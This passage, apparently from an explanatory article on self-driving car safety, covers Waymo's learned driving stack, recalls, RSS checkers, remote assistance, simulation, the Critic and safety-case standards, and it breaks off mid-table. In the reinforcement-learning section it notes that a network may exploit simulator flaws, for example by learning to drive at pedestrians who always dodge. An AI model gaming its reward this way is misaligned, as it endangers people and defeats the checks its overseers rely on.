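Another weakness is the copycat problem, which KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) names as one of two key challenges in training driving networks. Drivers usually keep doing what they did a moment ago, so a network can predict most recorded driving by repeating the car's last movement. It might then stay stopped after the light turns green because it was stopped a moment earlier. A test on recordings may not reveal this, since repeating the last movement also scores well in most of its scenes.

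Imitation also treats errors of the same size alike, even if their consequences differ. Steering 30 centimetres too far towards an empty lane might receive the same penalty as steering 30 centimetres too far towards a cyclist. In *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a 2025 talk from Waymo, Vanhoucke describes a partial remedy that resembles chatbot training. After the network has learned from recordings, it produces several possible movements for the same scene, and further training favours the ones that people prefer. In the talk's examples, a simulated driver that had come too close to a pedestrian learned to give way.

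### Learning from rewards in simulation

Reinforcement learning deals with these weaknesses more directly. The network drives in a simulator, and a program scores what happens. Training then makes the network more likely to repeat the decisions that led to good scores.

Suppose the network attempts the scene with the woman 100 times. In 60 attempts it slows down and hits nobody. In the other 40 it stays at 25 mph and hits her in two of them. The cost function above assigns 3.5 to each slower attempt and an average of 50 to the faster ones. Training therefore raises the probability of slowing down, even though the car avoided her in 38 of the 40 attempts at 25 mph. Training also includes the results of the network's own errors, so it can learn to steer back after drifting towards the kerb.

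With this method, someone must again choose weights, this time to set how the reward balances safety, progress and comfort. The network may also exploit any weakness in the simulator. For instance, if simulated pedestrians always jump out of the way, the network can learn to drive at them.

Waymo uses both imitation and reinforcement learning. It used to rely heavily on data from manual driving, but it now has far more driverless miles than manual ones. Imitating all of those driverless miles would also reproduce the system's mistakes, so the company looks for poor driving in them, generates better alternatives and trains on those. It also trains the network with reinforcement learning in simulation.

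### The Waymo Foundation Model

In Waymo's current design, the fast Sensor Fusion Encoder and the slower vision-language model, trained using Gemini, send their results to the World Decoder. The decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. Engineers train all three parts together, so a poor trajectory leads to corrections in the weights of both the encoder and the vision-language model.

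The two speeds suit different problems. If a child runs out from behind a parked car, the fast encoder has to detect the child within a fraction of a second. If a police officer is directing traffic around a crash, the car has more time but has to interpret the officer's gestures. Waymo cites the officer as a case where the vision-language model is crucial, and describes the model's output as "hints" to the driving system. Those hints are not always enough, and three months after publishing the example, Waymo recalled its entire fleet, partly because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

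The teacher models are too large to run in a car, so the smaller onboard student models learn to reproduce their outputs, a method called distillation. This can give the student more information than a recording does. A recording shows only that the woman waited, whereas the teacher might output a 70 percent chance that she waits, 25 percent that she crosses and 5 percent that she steps out and stops, and the student learns from all three numbers. Waymo reports that training a large teacher first improves the student more efficiently as the models grow.

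Other developers have the same problem. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes larger models as a foundation for developing models that fit in a car. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion weights, and its version for cars has about 2 billion, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese report on an industry conference.

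### Modular, end-to-end and hybrid designs

Developers connect perception to planning in several ways.

| Design | What perception passes to planning | Training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | A list of objects with fields that engineers chose | Each part separately | Early self-driving cars |
| Pure end-to-end | Learned numbers inside one network | The whole network together | EMMA |
| Hybrid | Learned numbers and a readable list of objects | The parts together | Waymo's current system |

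A modular system is easier to debug because engineers can see which part made a mistake. But the planner cannot use anything that the list of objects leaves out, even if the cameras captured it.

*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a research model from Waymo that shows how far a developer can simplify the design. The model, adapted from Gemini, takes in camera images, a route instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, and writes its planned path as text. In one example, it wrote 25 pairs of coordinates covering five seconds, the last 31.83 metres ahead. It can also list objects and lanes, and training it on those tasks together with planning improved its results on all of them.

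Hwang and colleagues are frank about what prevents EMMA from driving a real car:

- It cannot use lidar or radar, which limits its ability to judge positions in space.
- It processes at most four frames, so it has little memory of what happened earlier.
- Testing it in simulation requires realistic images, which take far more computation to generate than the movements of simulated cars.
- It is slow. A faster version without written reasoning produces three outputs a second, and a car at 65 mph travels nearly ten metres between them.
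- Its readable outputs may not match its path. It could list a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path that ignores her.

EMMA can also generate explanations of its decisions, but these are weak evidence of how it made them. It planned about equally well whether it generated the explanation before or after the path, and an explanation generated afterwards cannot have influenced the path.

Tesla replaced its old code with an end-to-end network. Like the British company Wayve, it argues that simple designs will win as developers add data and computing power. Wayve trains one large network for the whole driving task and expects it to adapt more easily to new cities. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) puts the company's funding at $2.8 billion. Lambert's *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (2026) reports that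 Mercedes-Benz has agreed to put Wayve's system in production cars within two years.

NVIDIA runs a conventional planner and a reasoning model side by side. Each proposes a trajectory, and another layer of software evaluates both and selects one in real time.

End-to-end drivers have also become much cheaper to build. KE:SAI trained a camera-only network with 68 million weights in under a day on a single machine with eight processors. In AlpaSim, NVIDIA's own simulator, it outperformed two earlier Alpamayo models, the first of which NVIDIA had trained on 80,000 hours of driving. A good score in a simulator is still far from evidence that a network can drive millions of miles without a human driver.

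### Waymo's argument and the best reply

In August 2026 Waymo published an essay against pure end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns pixels into steering commands. Waymo warned that engineers cannot easily understand how such a network makes decisions. It considers a separate onboard check on every trajectory essential for a driverless car.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. He also pointed out that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot try again after a mistake.

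Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read the essay as an attack on Tesla, although the essay does not name the company. Waymo benefits if regulators and the public adopt its standards, because it has spent more than 15 years building a system that meets them. The essay gives no results from Waymo's tests of end-to-end systems, so outsiders cannot judge how far those systems fell short or whether newer ones would do better.

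The best reply is that the designs have largely converged. Understanding AI argued this before the August essay appeared, based on interviews with executives and on published research. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has noted that "end-to-end" describes a training method, which engineers can use on a system with several parts. Waymo trains its own system this way. Without the Sensor Fusion Encoder, its model would look much like Tesla's or Wayve's. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", which suggests that its design is less uniform than its marketing implies.

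This reply is persuasive about how companies build and train their networks, but less so about how they check them. Engineers can compare Waymo's list of objects with what was on the road, and other software can test each trajectory against that list. Hwang and colleagues, also at Waymo, found no way to guarantee this kind of consistency in EMMA.

Calling end-to-end systems "black boxes" overstates Waymo's advantage, though, because Waymo's planner also relies on learned parameters that nobody can interpret. Waymo's record shows that a hybrid system can operate on a large scale without a human driver, but it cannot show that a pure end-to-end system would fail. A company that could prove its network safe another way would not need Waymo's design.

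### The pickup that two cars hit

Two recalls from 2024 show how a car can go wrong after its sensors have detected an obstacle. Waymo described the first in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a center turn lane. It was towing a pickup backwards with the trailing wheels turned to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

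Waymo's software had incorrectly predicted the pickup's movement. The company did not explain why, but a likely reason is that towed vehicles nearly always swing back into line. Suppose the software gave only a 0.1 percent chance that the pickup would stay in the lane. With the cost function above, continuing would have a cost of 1 and slowing down would have a cost of at least 3.5, so the planner would continue, which would be the right choice if the prediction were accurate.

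The second collision is more worrying than the first. If one human driver misjudges a strange load, the next may well notice the danger, but Waymo's cars ran the same software, so the same situation was likely to produce the same mistake until engineers changed the software. The recall covered 444 vehicles. Waymo began installing an update nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January.

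### The pole with a low damage score

The second recall followed a crash in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024. An empty Waymo car on its way to collect a passenger pulled over and hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph, but nobody was hurt. According to The Robot Report, the poles in the alley stood level with the road, without a kerb, and yellow lines marked the path for vehicles.

The car's perception system had given the pole a low damage score. Waymo does not define this score, but it appears to estimate how much harm hitting an object would do. A car needs something of this kind, because otherwise it might brake hard for leaves or an empty plastic bag. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision:

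1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave it a low damage score.
3. It was in the car's intended path, for instance because the car was pulling over.
4. There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

The cost function shows how this could happen. Suppose the planner multiplies the chance of a collision by the damage score, and a path has a 90 percent chance of touching the pole. With a score of 1, the collision term is 1,000 × 0.9 × 1, or 900, and the planner will choose almost any other path. With a score of 0.001, the term is 0.9, which is less than the penalty for a small delay. A test that only counted detected objects would have recorded the pole's detection as a success.

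Waymo corrected the software and the map on 672 vehicles. The software update improved the response to poles in general, while the map update added hard edges next to poles Waymo knew about. Neither update guarantees a correct decision about other hazards. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop.

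The pole collision is also relevant to the argument about design. A pure end-to-end network might have had no damage score to get wrong, and could in principle have learned from images that a pole is solid. But if it had hit the pole anyway, engineers would have had no score to inspect. Waymo's engineers could identify the wrong score and a missing line on the map, and updated every affected car within 16 days.

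## Software that checks the driving model

Waymo's engineers discovered the error in the pole's damage score only after a car hit the pole. A second program in the car that checked each trajectory before the car followed it might have caught the error in time.

Engineers call this a doer/checker design. The doer is the planner, which can be a very large network. The checker is a smaller program that accepts or rejects each trajectory the planner proposes. It can be smaller because it only has to work out whether a given path would hit something or break a rule, while the planner has to find one good path through a busy junction among thousands. The check can take a few lines of arithmetic for each nearby object. Engineers can read a program that small and sometimes prove that it does what they intended, which they cannot do with a planner's weights.

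A checker is useful only if it rarely rejects a good trajectory, because each wrong rejection makes the car brake unnecessarily, and the driver behind might not stop in time. If it checks ten trajectories a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, a car will brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. With all 4,488 of Waymo's cars on the road, that would happen about 160 times an hour.

### A following distance with a proof

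In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules simple enough for a checker to apply. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance technology. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. They do not guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop other drivers from hitting it.

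One rule sets the smallest safe gap between a car and the car ahead in the same lane:

d = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½aρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)² / (2b<sub>r</sub>) − v<sub>f</sub>² / (2b<sub>f</sub>)

- d is the gap between the two cars. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.
- v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate before it responds.
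- b<sub>r</sub> is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- b<sub>f</sub> is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph, with a response time of 0.5 seconds. The rear car might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and will brake at 4 or more. The front car might brake at 8.

1. During the response time, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5², or 10.25 metres, and reaches 21 metres per second.
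2. It then needs 21² / (2 × 4), or 55.1 metres, to stop.
3. The front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8), or 25 metres.
4. The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, which the rear car covers in two seconds.

To prove that this works, suppose the rear car begins with a safe gap. If the gap later becomes unsafe, the rule requires the car to start braking within ρ seconds, at a rate of at least b<sub>r</sub>. The formula allows for that response and for the front car's hardest braking, so the rear car cannot hit the front one before it stops or the gap becomes safe again. A stopped car may not move off until the gap is safe. The same argument then applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so it covers the whole trip.

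The checker can also assess each nearby car separately. If the self-driving car could accelerate gently around one car but must brake for another, it brakes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) translated the rules into formal models for verification, with separate theorems for cars moving in the same direction and cars moving towards each other.

The guarantee depends on the values engineers choose. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car in the example can hit it at about 14 mph. Engineers could prevent this by assuming that the front car might stop instantly, but the safe gap would then be 65 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into it. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², a rear car that always brakes at 8 m/s² would need only 13 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what each driver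 may assume about the others.

### Objects missing from the list

The rule checks the gap to every object on perception's list. If a car has stopped 50 metres ahead, v<sub>f</sub> is zero and the safe gap is 65 metres, so the checker rejects any path that does not brake. If perception has missed the stopped car, the checker calculates no gap to it and accepts a path straight into it. The proof remains valid because it applies only when the list is complete.

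Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. If each system misses an object once in 100,000 hours and the misses are unrelated, both will miss it once in ten billion hours. In practice, misses are often related. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, the camera and lidar detectors both missed 31 percent of objects. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed only about 21 percent.

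A checker can also allow for perception errors. With the correction method of Miao and colleagues, it could apply the RSS rule to the most dangerous situation that fits the network's output. Experts must first list the conditions that affect the network, such as fog or rain, and they may miss some. The method must also avoid the trivial solution of always stopping.

### Waymo's validation layer

According to Waymo, its onboard check tests every trajectory the driving model proposes against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. A physical constraint might be how sharply a car can turn at a given speed before its tyres lose grip.

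This sounds much like RSS, but the company also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. One sensible reason for that is that traffic law has exceptions, and a fixed rule against crossing a solid line would leave a car stuck behind a crashed lorry. Another is that the layer has to estimate what other people will do before it can tell whether a path risks a collision.

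However, the layer's use of AI weakens Waymo's description of it as "independent". The layer seems to be a separate program, so it can reject a path whatever score the planner gave it. It would be more independent if it also had its own perception and training data, but Waymo does not claim either. Waymo says that the World Decoder, which generates the trajectories, also generates signals for validating them. The structured list of objects used for safety checks comes from the same foundation model. The layer may contain some hand-written limits that override everything else, and engineers could verify those, but they could not prove a learned check safe in the way they can with RSS.

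A checker lets through many more dangerous paths when the same perception errors mislead both it and the planner. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 miles and the checker misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in 100 million miles, or about once every 25 weeks for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. If a tenth of the dangerous paths come from perception errors that also mislead the checker, one gets through about every million miles, or four times a week.

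In July 2026 Waymo recalled cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the validation layer was running in those cars, as Waymo's posts imply, it accepted the trajectories. A checker that relies on the same failed recognition would probably accept them.

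Checks based on traffic law can also miss temporary restrictions. Before the November 2026 recall, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling road block, in which a California Highway Patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police use this manoeuvre to impose a temporary speed limit that no sign displays. A program that checked the car's path only against posted limits and lane markings would not flag the attempt to pass.

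### What happens after a rejection

Waymo does not explain what its cars do when the checker rejects the planner's path, but there are several standard options. The planner can offer its next-best path, or the car can follow a fallback trajectory that ends in a stop. For example, each path the checker accepts might end in a stop, so that if the checker rejects the next path a tenth of a second later, the car can keep following the previous one until it stops.

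A car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind, so the ADS should try to reach the hard shoulder first.

If the car is uncertain but not in immediate danger, it can ask a person. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of oddly placed traffic cones that might close either of two lanes. The car sends a question, and a remote assistant looks at the camera feeds and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, then indicates which lane is closed. In harder cases, the assistant can draw a path for the car to consider. The car keeps driving or waiting until it gets an answer, which it may reject. If it stops and cannot continue, Waymo sends someone to collect it.

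Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The median one-way signal delay between a car and an assistance centre is 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. A full answer takes seconds, including the time the assistant needs to look and reply.

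Many details about remote assistance come from letters that companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks must stay safe even if no remote assistant answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo writes that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an assistant replies, and pull over if they lose the connection. It also describes a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo had used the tool only in training.

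*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how much of a car's safety record depends on remote staff. The report also cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Waymo says its software can refuse unsafe advice, but it did not do so in this case. A car usually requests help because its software is uncertain, so the software may be poor at evaluating the answer.

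### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and people posted videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions.

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the car sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

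According to the timeline Waymo (2026) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

A queue like this can grow quickly once requests exceed capacity. If assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, 300 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the next car will wait 15 minutes.

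Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the state counts as needing outside help. Waymo says some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and more than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that "over 1500" robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts stops, not cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which matches Waymo's percentage.

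The stops did more harm than Waymo's filing suggests. The company told the commission that it could not speculate about emergency crews' experience, but according to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

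The power cut exposed a weakness that tests of a single car would miss. Waiting for confirmation at a dark junction is cautious for one car, but when hundreds of cars do it at once, they overload the few assistants and block the streets while they wait. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment and had not adapted them to the size of its fleet.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. With less human checking, the cars have to rely more on their own interpretation of the junction. Other widespread events can still stop them. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

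### Checking the driver in simulation

Waymo also tests its software before installing it in cars, mostly in simulation. The simplest method is to replay a recorded drive with the new software in control, but the other road users then repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, a recorded van behind may drive through the car, and the test will record a collision that a real driver would have avoided. In a closed-loop simulation, the van's simulated driver would brake in response.

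Waymo's Simulator is itself a set of learned models. It can represent a scene as a list of objects with positions and speeds, which takes little enough computation to run on a huge scale. It can also generate the camera images and lidar points that the car would receive, so engineers can test perception and planning together.

In February Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates such sensor data. The company built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D worlds and learned from a very large collection of videos. Further training taught it to produce lidar data as well. Engineers can control it in three ways:

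- They can change how the car drives, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way.
- They can change the layout of the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- They can describe changes in words, such as snow or night-time, or ask for an entirely new scene.

The World Model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with lidar. Older methods reconstruct a scene from recorded images, and the picture breaks down if the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route. A generative model can fill in the missing views, but with invented content. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road. Its fleet has little or no lidar data on such things, so engineers have little to compare the generated lidar points with.

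To measure a simulator's realism, engineers can hide the end of a recorded scene, have the simulator continue it many times, and check how often the simulated road users do what the real ones did. If pedestrians step into the road in 12 percent of recordings but only 3 percent of simulations, the simulated streets are too easy. For sensor data, engineers can run the same detector on a real scene and a generated copy and compare the results. The most useful test would compare how often an event such as hard braking occurs in simulation with how often it later occurs on the road with the same software.

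Waymo's announcement reports none of these results for the World Model. The Decoder also noted the lack of benchmark results or independent evaluations. The company calls the simulations "hyper-realistic", but the public evidence for this consists of selected videos.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator can match road results for one version of the driving software and still be wrong about the next. For example, a simulator might predict one version's crash rate to within one in a billion. Engineers then change the planner, and the new version occasionally makes an odd movement that confuses human drivers and causes a crash one time in 100 million. The simulator may show no crashes, because the earlier test didn't require it to model that confusion. The researchers conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving software itself.

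That is a strong objection to using simulated miles to prove a crash rate, which matters for the safety case, but a weaker objection to using simulation to find faults. If a simulated car hits a realistic cyclist, engineers can examine the scene and correct the software even if the simulator's overall crash rate is inaccurate.

### The Critic

Waymo uses another learned system, the Critic, to score the millions of miles its fleet drives each week and tens of billions of simulated miles, because people couldn't watch it all. The Critic checks for unsafe or illegal driving and rates comfort, such as how smoothly a car brakes. Waymo uses the poor driving it finds to retrain the Driver, then runs the new version in the Simulator, where the Critic verifies the fix.

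Incidents that the Critic misses are hard to find. Suppose it misses 100 bad incidents in a week in which the fleet drives 4 million miles. Reviewers sampling unflagged driving at random would have to watch about 40,000 miles to find one, which would take 1,600 hours at 25 mph. Reviewing only the incidents the Critic flags would be much quicker, but the only mistakes it would reveal are false alarms.

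### Shared blind spots

Waymo warns in its essay that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo adapts the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, so the same knowledge may be missing from all three.

The towed pickup that two Waymo cars hit in 2023 illustrates the danger, although those cars ran older software. If the foundation model behind the Driver, Simulator and Critic had wrongly learned that towed vehicles always swing back into line, the Driver would predict that the pickup would move out of the way. The simulated pickup would do so, the Driver would pass the test, and the Critic would give it a good score for driving calmly past the tow truck. The three results would agree, but they would count as only one piece of evidence because they all depend on the same error.

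Waymo's design offers some protection because the Simulator's structured states record where each object is. A program can therefore detect a simulated collision by geometry, without relying on the Critic's judgment. This would not help with the pickup, because the simulation would contain no collision to detect.

Recordings from the road are better evidence because a real pickup's position doesn't depend on what the model predicts. The car's own measurements show impacts and hard braking, and riders and local residents report problems that the Critic may have missed. But a dangerous event is recorded only after a car has been in danger, and even a large fleet may have no recordings of very rare events.

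Genie 3 learned from videos that Waymo's cars did not record, so the World Model may include situations missing from the foundation model's training data. The separate training data may also mean that the Simulator shares less with the Driver than Waymo's earlier description implies, though Waymo does not explain how the two models fit together. The separate data would help less if Genie 3 and Gemini, which Waymo used to train the Driver's vision-language model, learned from many of the same videos.

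People can also catch errors that all three systems share, and Waymo says it adds expert judgment to its automated measurements. How much this helps depends on which drives the experts review. If the Critic chooses the drives, the experts are less likely to see errors it misses, so some drives should be chosen at random or drawn from outside complaints.

To measure the problem directly, engineers could remove all towed vehicles from the training data of a test version of the foundation model, build a Driver, Simulator and Critic from it, and count how many of the resulting errors the Critic flags. They could then repeat the test with a Critic trained separately. Any additional errors the separate Critic caught would show how much protection Waymo loses by using one model for all three. Waymo's posts report no such experiment.

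## The argument that a learned driver is safe enough

Before a company takes the human driver out of its cars, it has to combine the evidence from its simulations, road tests and onboard checks into one argument that the cars are safe enough. This argument and its evidence make up the safety case that the new UN rules require. Engineers have had to rethink how to build a safety case for a learned driver, because the car industry's older safety methods assume that people wrote the software.

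### Failing with nothing broken

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken wire, a number corrupted by a memory chip or a programmer's mistake. Engineers list the hazards these could cause and rate each one by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent harm. Higher ratings bring stricter rules for design and testing.

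A trained network can cause a crash while every chip and every line of code works as designed. If its training data contained few wheelchair users, it may fail to detect one. Backup computers are a common protection against broken chips, but a backup running the same network would miss the same person.

Testing under ISO 26262 also depends on a specification. For example, engineers can specify that the brakes must reach full force within 0.3 seconds and then measure whether they do. Nobody can specify what counts as a pedestrian that completely, so training examples take the place of the specification. Those examples are only a sample of the people the car will meet.

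Code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run, also loses its value for neural networks. In hand-written code, low coverage means that untested branches may contain mistakes. The code that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a single picture of an empty road can exercise nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which code coverage does not measure.

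### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 (2022) extends the analysis to hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough. Engineers usually call it SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality". It covers performance limits, such as a camera's poor view in fog, and misuse that a manufacturer could foresee, but not deliberate attacks. Engineers sort driving scenarios into four areas:

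| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses in daylight, and tests confirm that the car stops | A pedestrian in dark clothes crosses at dusk, and tests show that the detector often misses her |
| Unknown | A cyclist carries a ladder, which nobody has tested but the car would handle | A towed pickup sticks out into the next lane, as in Phoenix before Waymo knew of the problem |

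When a known scenario is too dangerous, engineers change the system or narrow its operational design domain, for instance by excluding fog, and test again. They search for unknown hazards by driving on real roads and varying scenarios in simulation, and they add every hazard they find to the known ones.

Engineers can estimate how often the car will meet a new type of hazard, even though they cannot count the hazards they have not found. Suppose they sort 10,000 difficult moments from the road by type, and 50 of the types appear only once. The Good–Turing formula, a standard statistical estimate, puts the chance that the next difficult moment is of a new type at about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5 percent. The estimate applies only to roads and weather like those in the sample, and it does not measure how dangerous the new type will be.

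### ISO/PAS 8800 as a procedure

ISO 21448 leaves each company to decide what evidence to collect about a trained network. ISO published a more detailed procedure in December 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800, which runs to 172 pages and concentrates on machine learning. The contents of an August 2024 draft from ISO show the main steps, illustrated here with wheelchair users:

1. Safety requirements: engineers turn a safety goal for the whole car into requirements for the AI, such as how often it may miss a wheelchair user within 50 metres.
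2. Architecture: they choose a type of model and add protective measures, such as a second detector that works differently.
3. Data: they analyse which gaps in the data could cause harm, write requirements for the data set, then design it, build it and check it. They also maintain it afterwards, because new kinds of wheelchair appear.
4. Verification and validation: they test the model alone, then inside the larger system, in simulation and on real roads.
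5. Safety analysis: they trace the errors they found to their causes, such as too few pictures of wheelchairs from behind.
6. Assurance argument: they assemble the results into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
7. Operation: they collect data from cars on the road and periodically re-examine the argument.
8. Retraining: if they retrain the model, they validate it and approve it again before sending it to cars.

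The steps form a loop, since a problem in testing can send engineers back to the data or the requirements. The draft also has an annex on where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning and how to adapt its rules for systems and software.

Two other documents overlap with this procedure. UL 4600, an American standard, lists what a safety case for an entire autonomous product has to address. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for a single trained component.

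| | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 | AMLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI in road vehicles | A whole autonomous product, including its operation and upkeep | One machine-learning component |
| Main content | A development and monitoring procedure | Topics the safety case must cover | Six stages, 34 documents and templates for the argument |
| Edition | First, 2024; ISO lists it for revision | Third, 2023 | Version 1.1, 2021 |

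A company could use UL 4600 for the car, ISO/PAS 8800 for its AI and AMLAS for the pedestrian detector. None of the three sets a maximum crash rate. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists two newer methods. AMLAS-r adds arguments about reliability, and the BIG Argument is a 2025 framework for AI safety cases from a group that includes some of AMLAS's creators.

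### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines claims, evidence and arguments as the three kinds of content in a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough in daylight". Evidence consists of facts, such as the result that the detector found 9,800 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here, it would have to show that the test pictures resemble the roads where the car will drive and that finding 98 percent of pedestrians is enough.

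The argument linking the evidence to the claim is often the weakest part of a safety case. A test result may be accurate and the claim still false because the test images came from a different city than the one where the car will drive. Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom, so that a reviewer can check each link separately.

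### A complete safety case: SMIRK

Companies rarely publish a safety case, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one in full, along with the software and 185 gigabytes of data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians, which Swedish researchers and companies built in a simulator. It is a level 1 system, so a person drives and SMIRK only brakes.

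When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, compresses that part of the image and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests the object looks unlike anything in the training data, so SMIRK does not brake. Finally, a few written rules reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.

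SMIRK's operating conditions are deliberately easy. It works on single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The argument runs from the top claim to the evidence like this:

1. The top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements in these conditions.
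2. Two hazards determine the requirements. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, though the driver could still brake. It might also brake for no reason, which the driver would have no chance to counteract.
3. SMIRK must therefore recognise pedestrians, and it must reject objects that do not resemble its training data. The team turned both requirements into numerical targets.
4. Smaller claims state that the data are sufficient, that the team trained the model properly, that independent tests show it meets the targets, and that it still does so inside the complete system.
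5. Test results, data reports and development logs support these claims.

The simulator had eight human figures and five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes. The team ran 4,928 scenarios with the figures and 100 with the shapes, varying speed, direction and distance. The team trained the network on only three of the figures, two men and a woman. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model then tested it on three figures that were not in its training data: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

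| Target | Required | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
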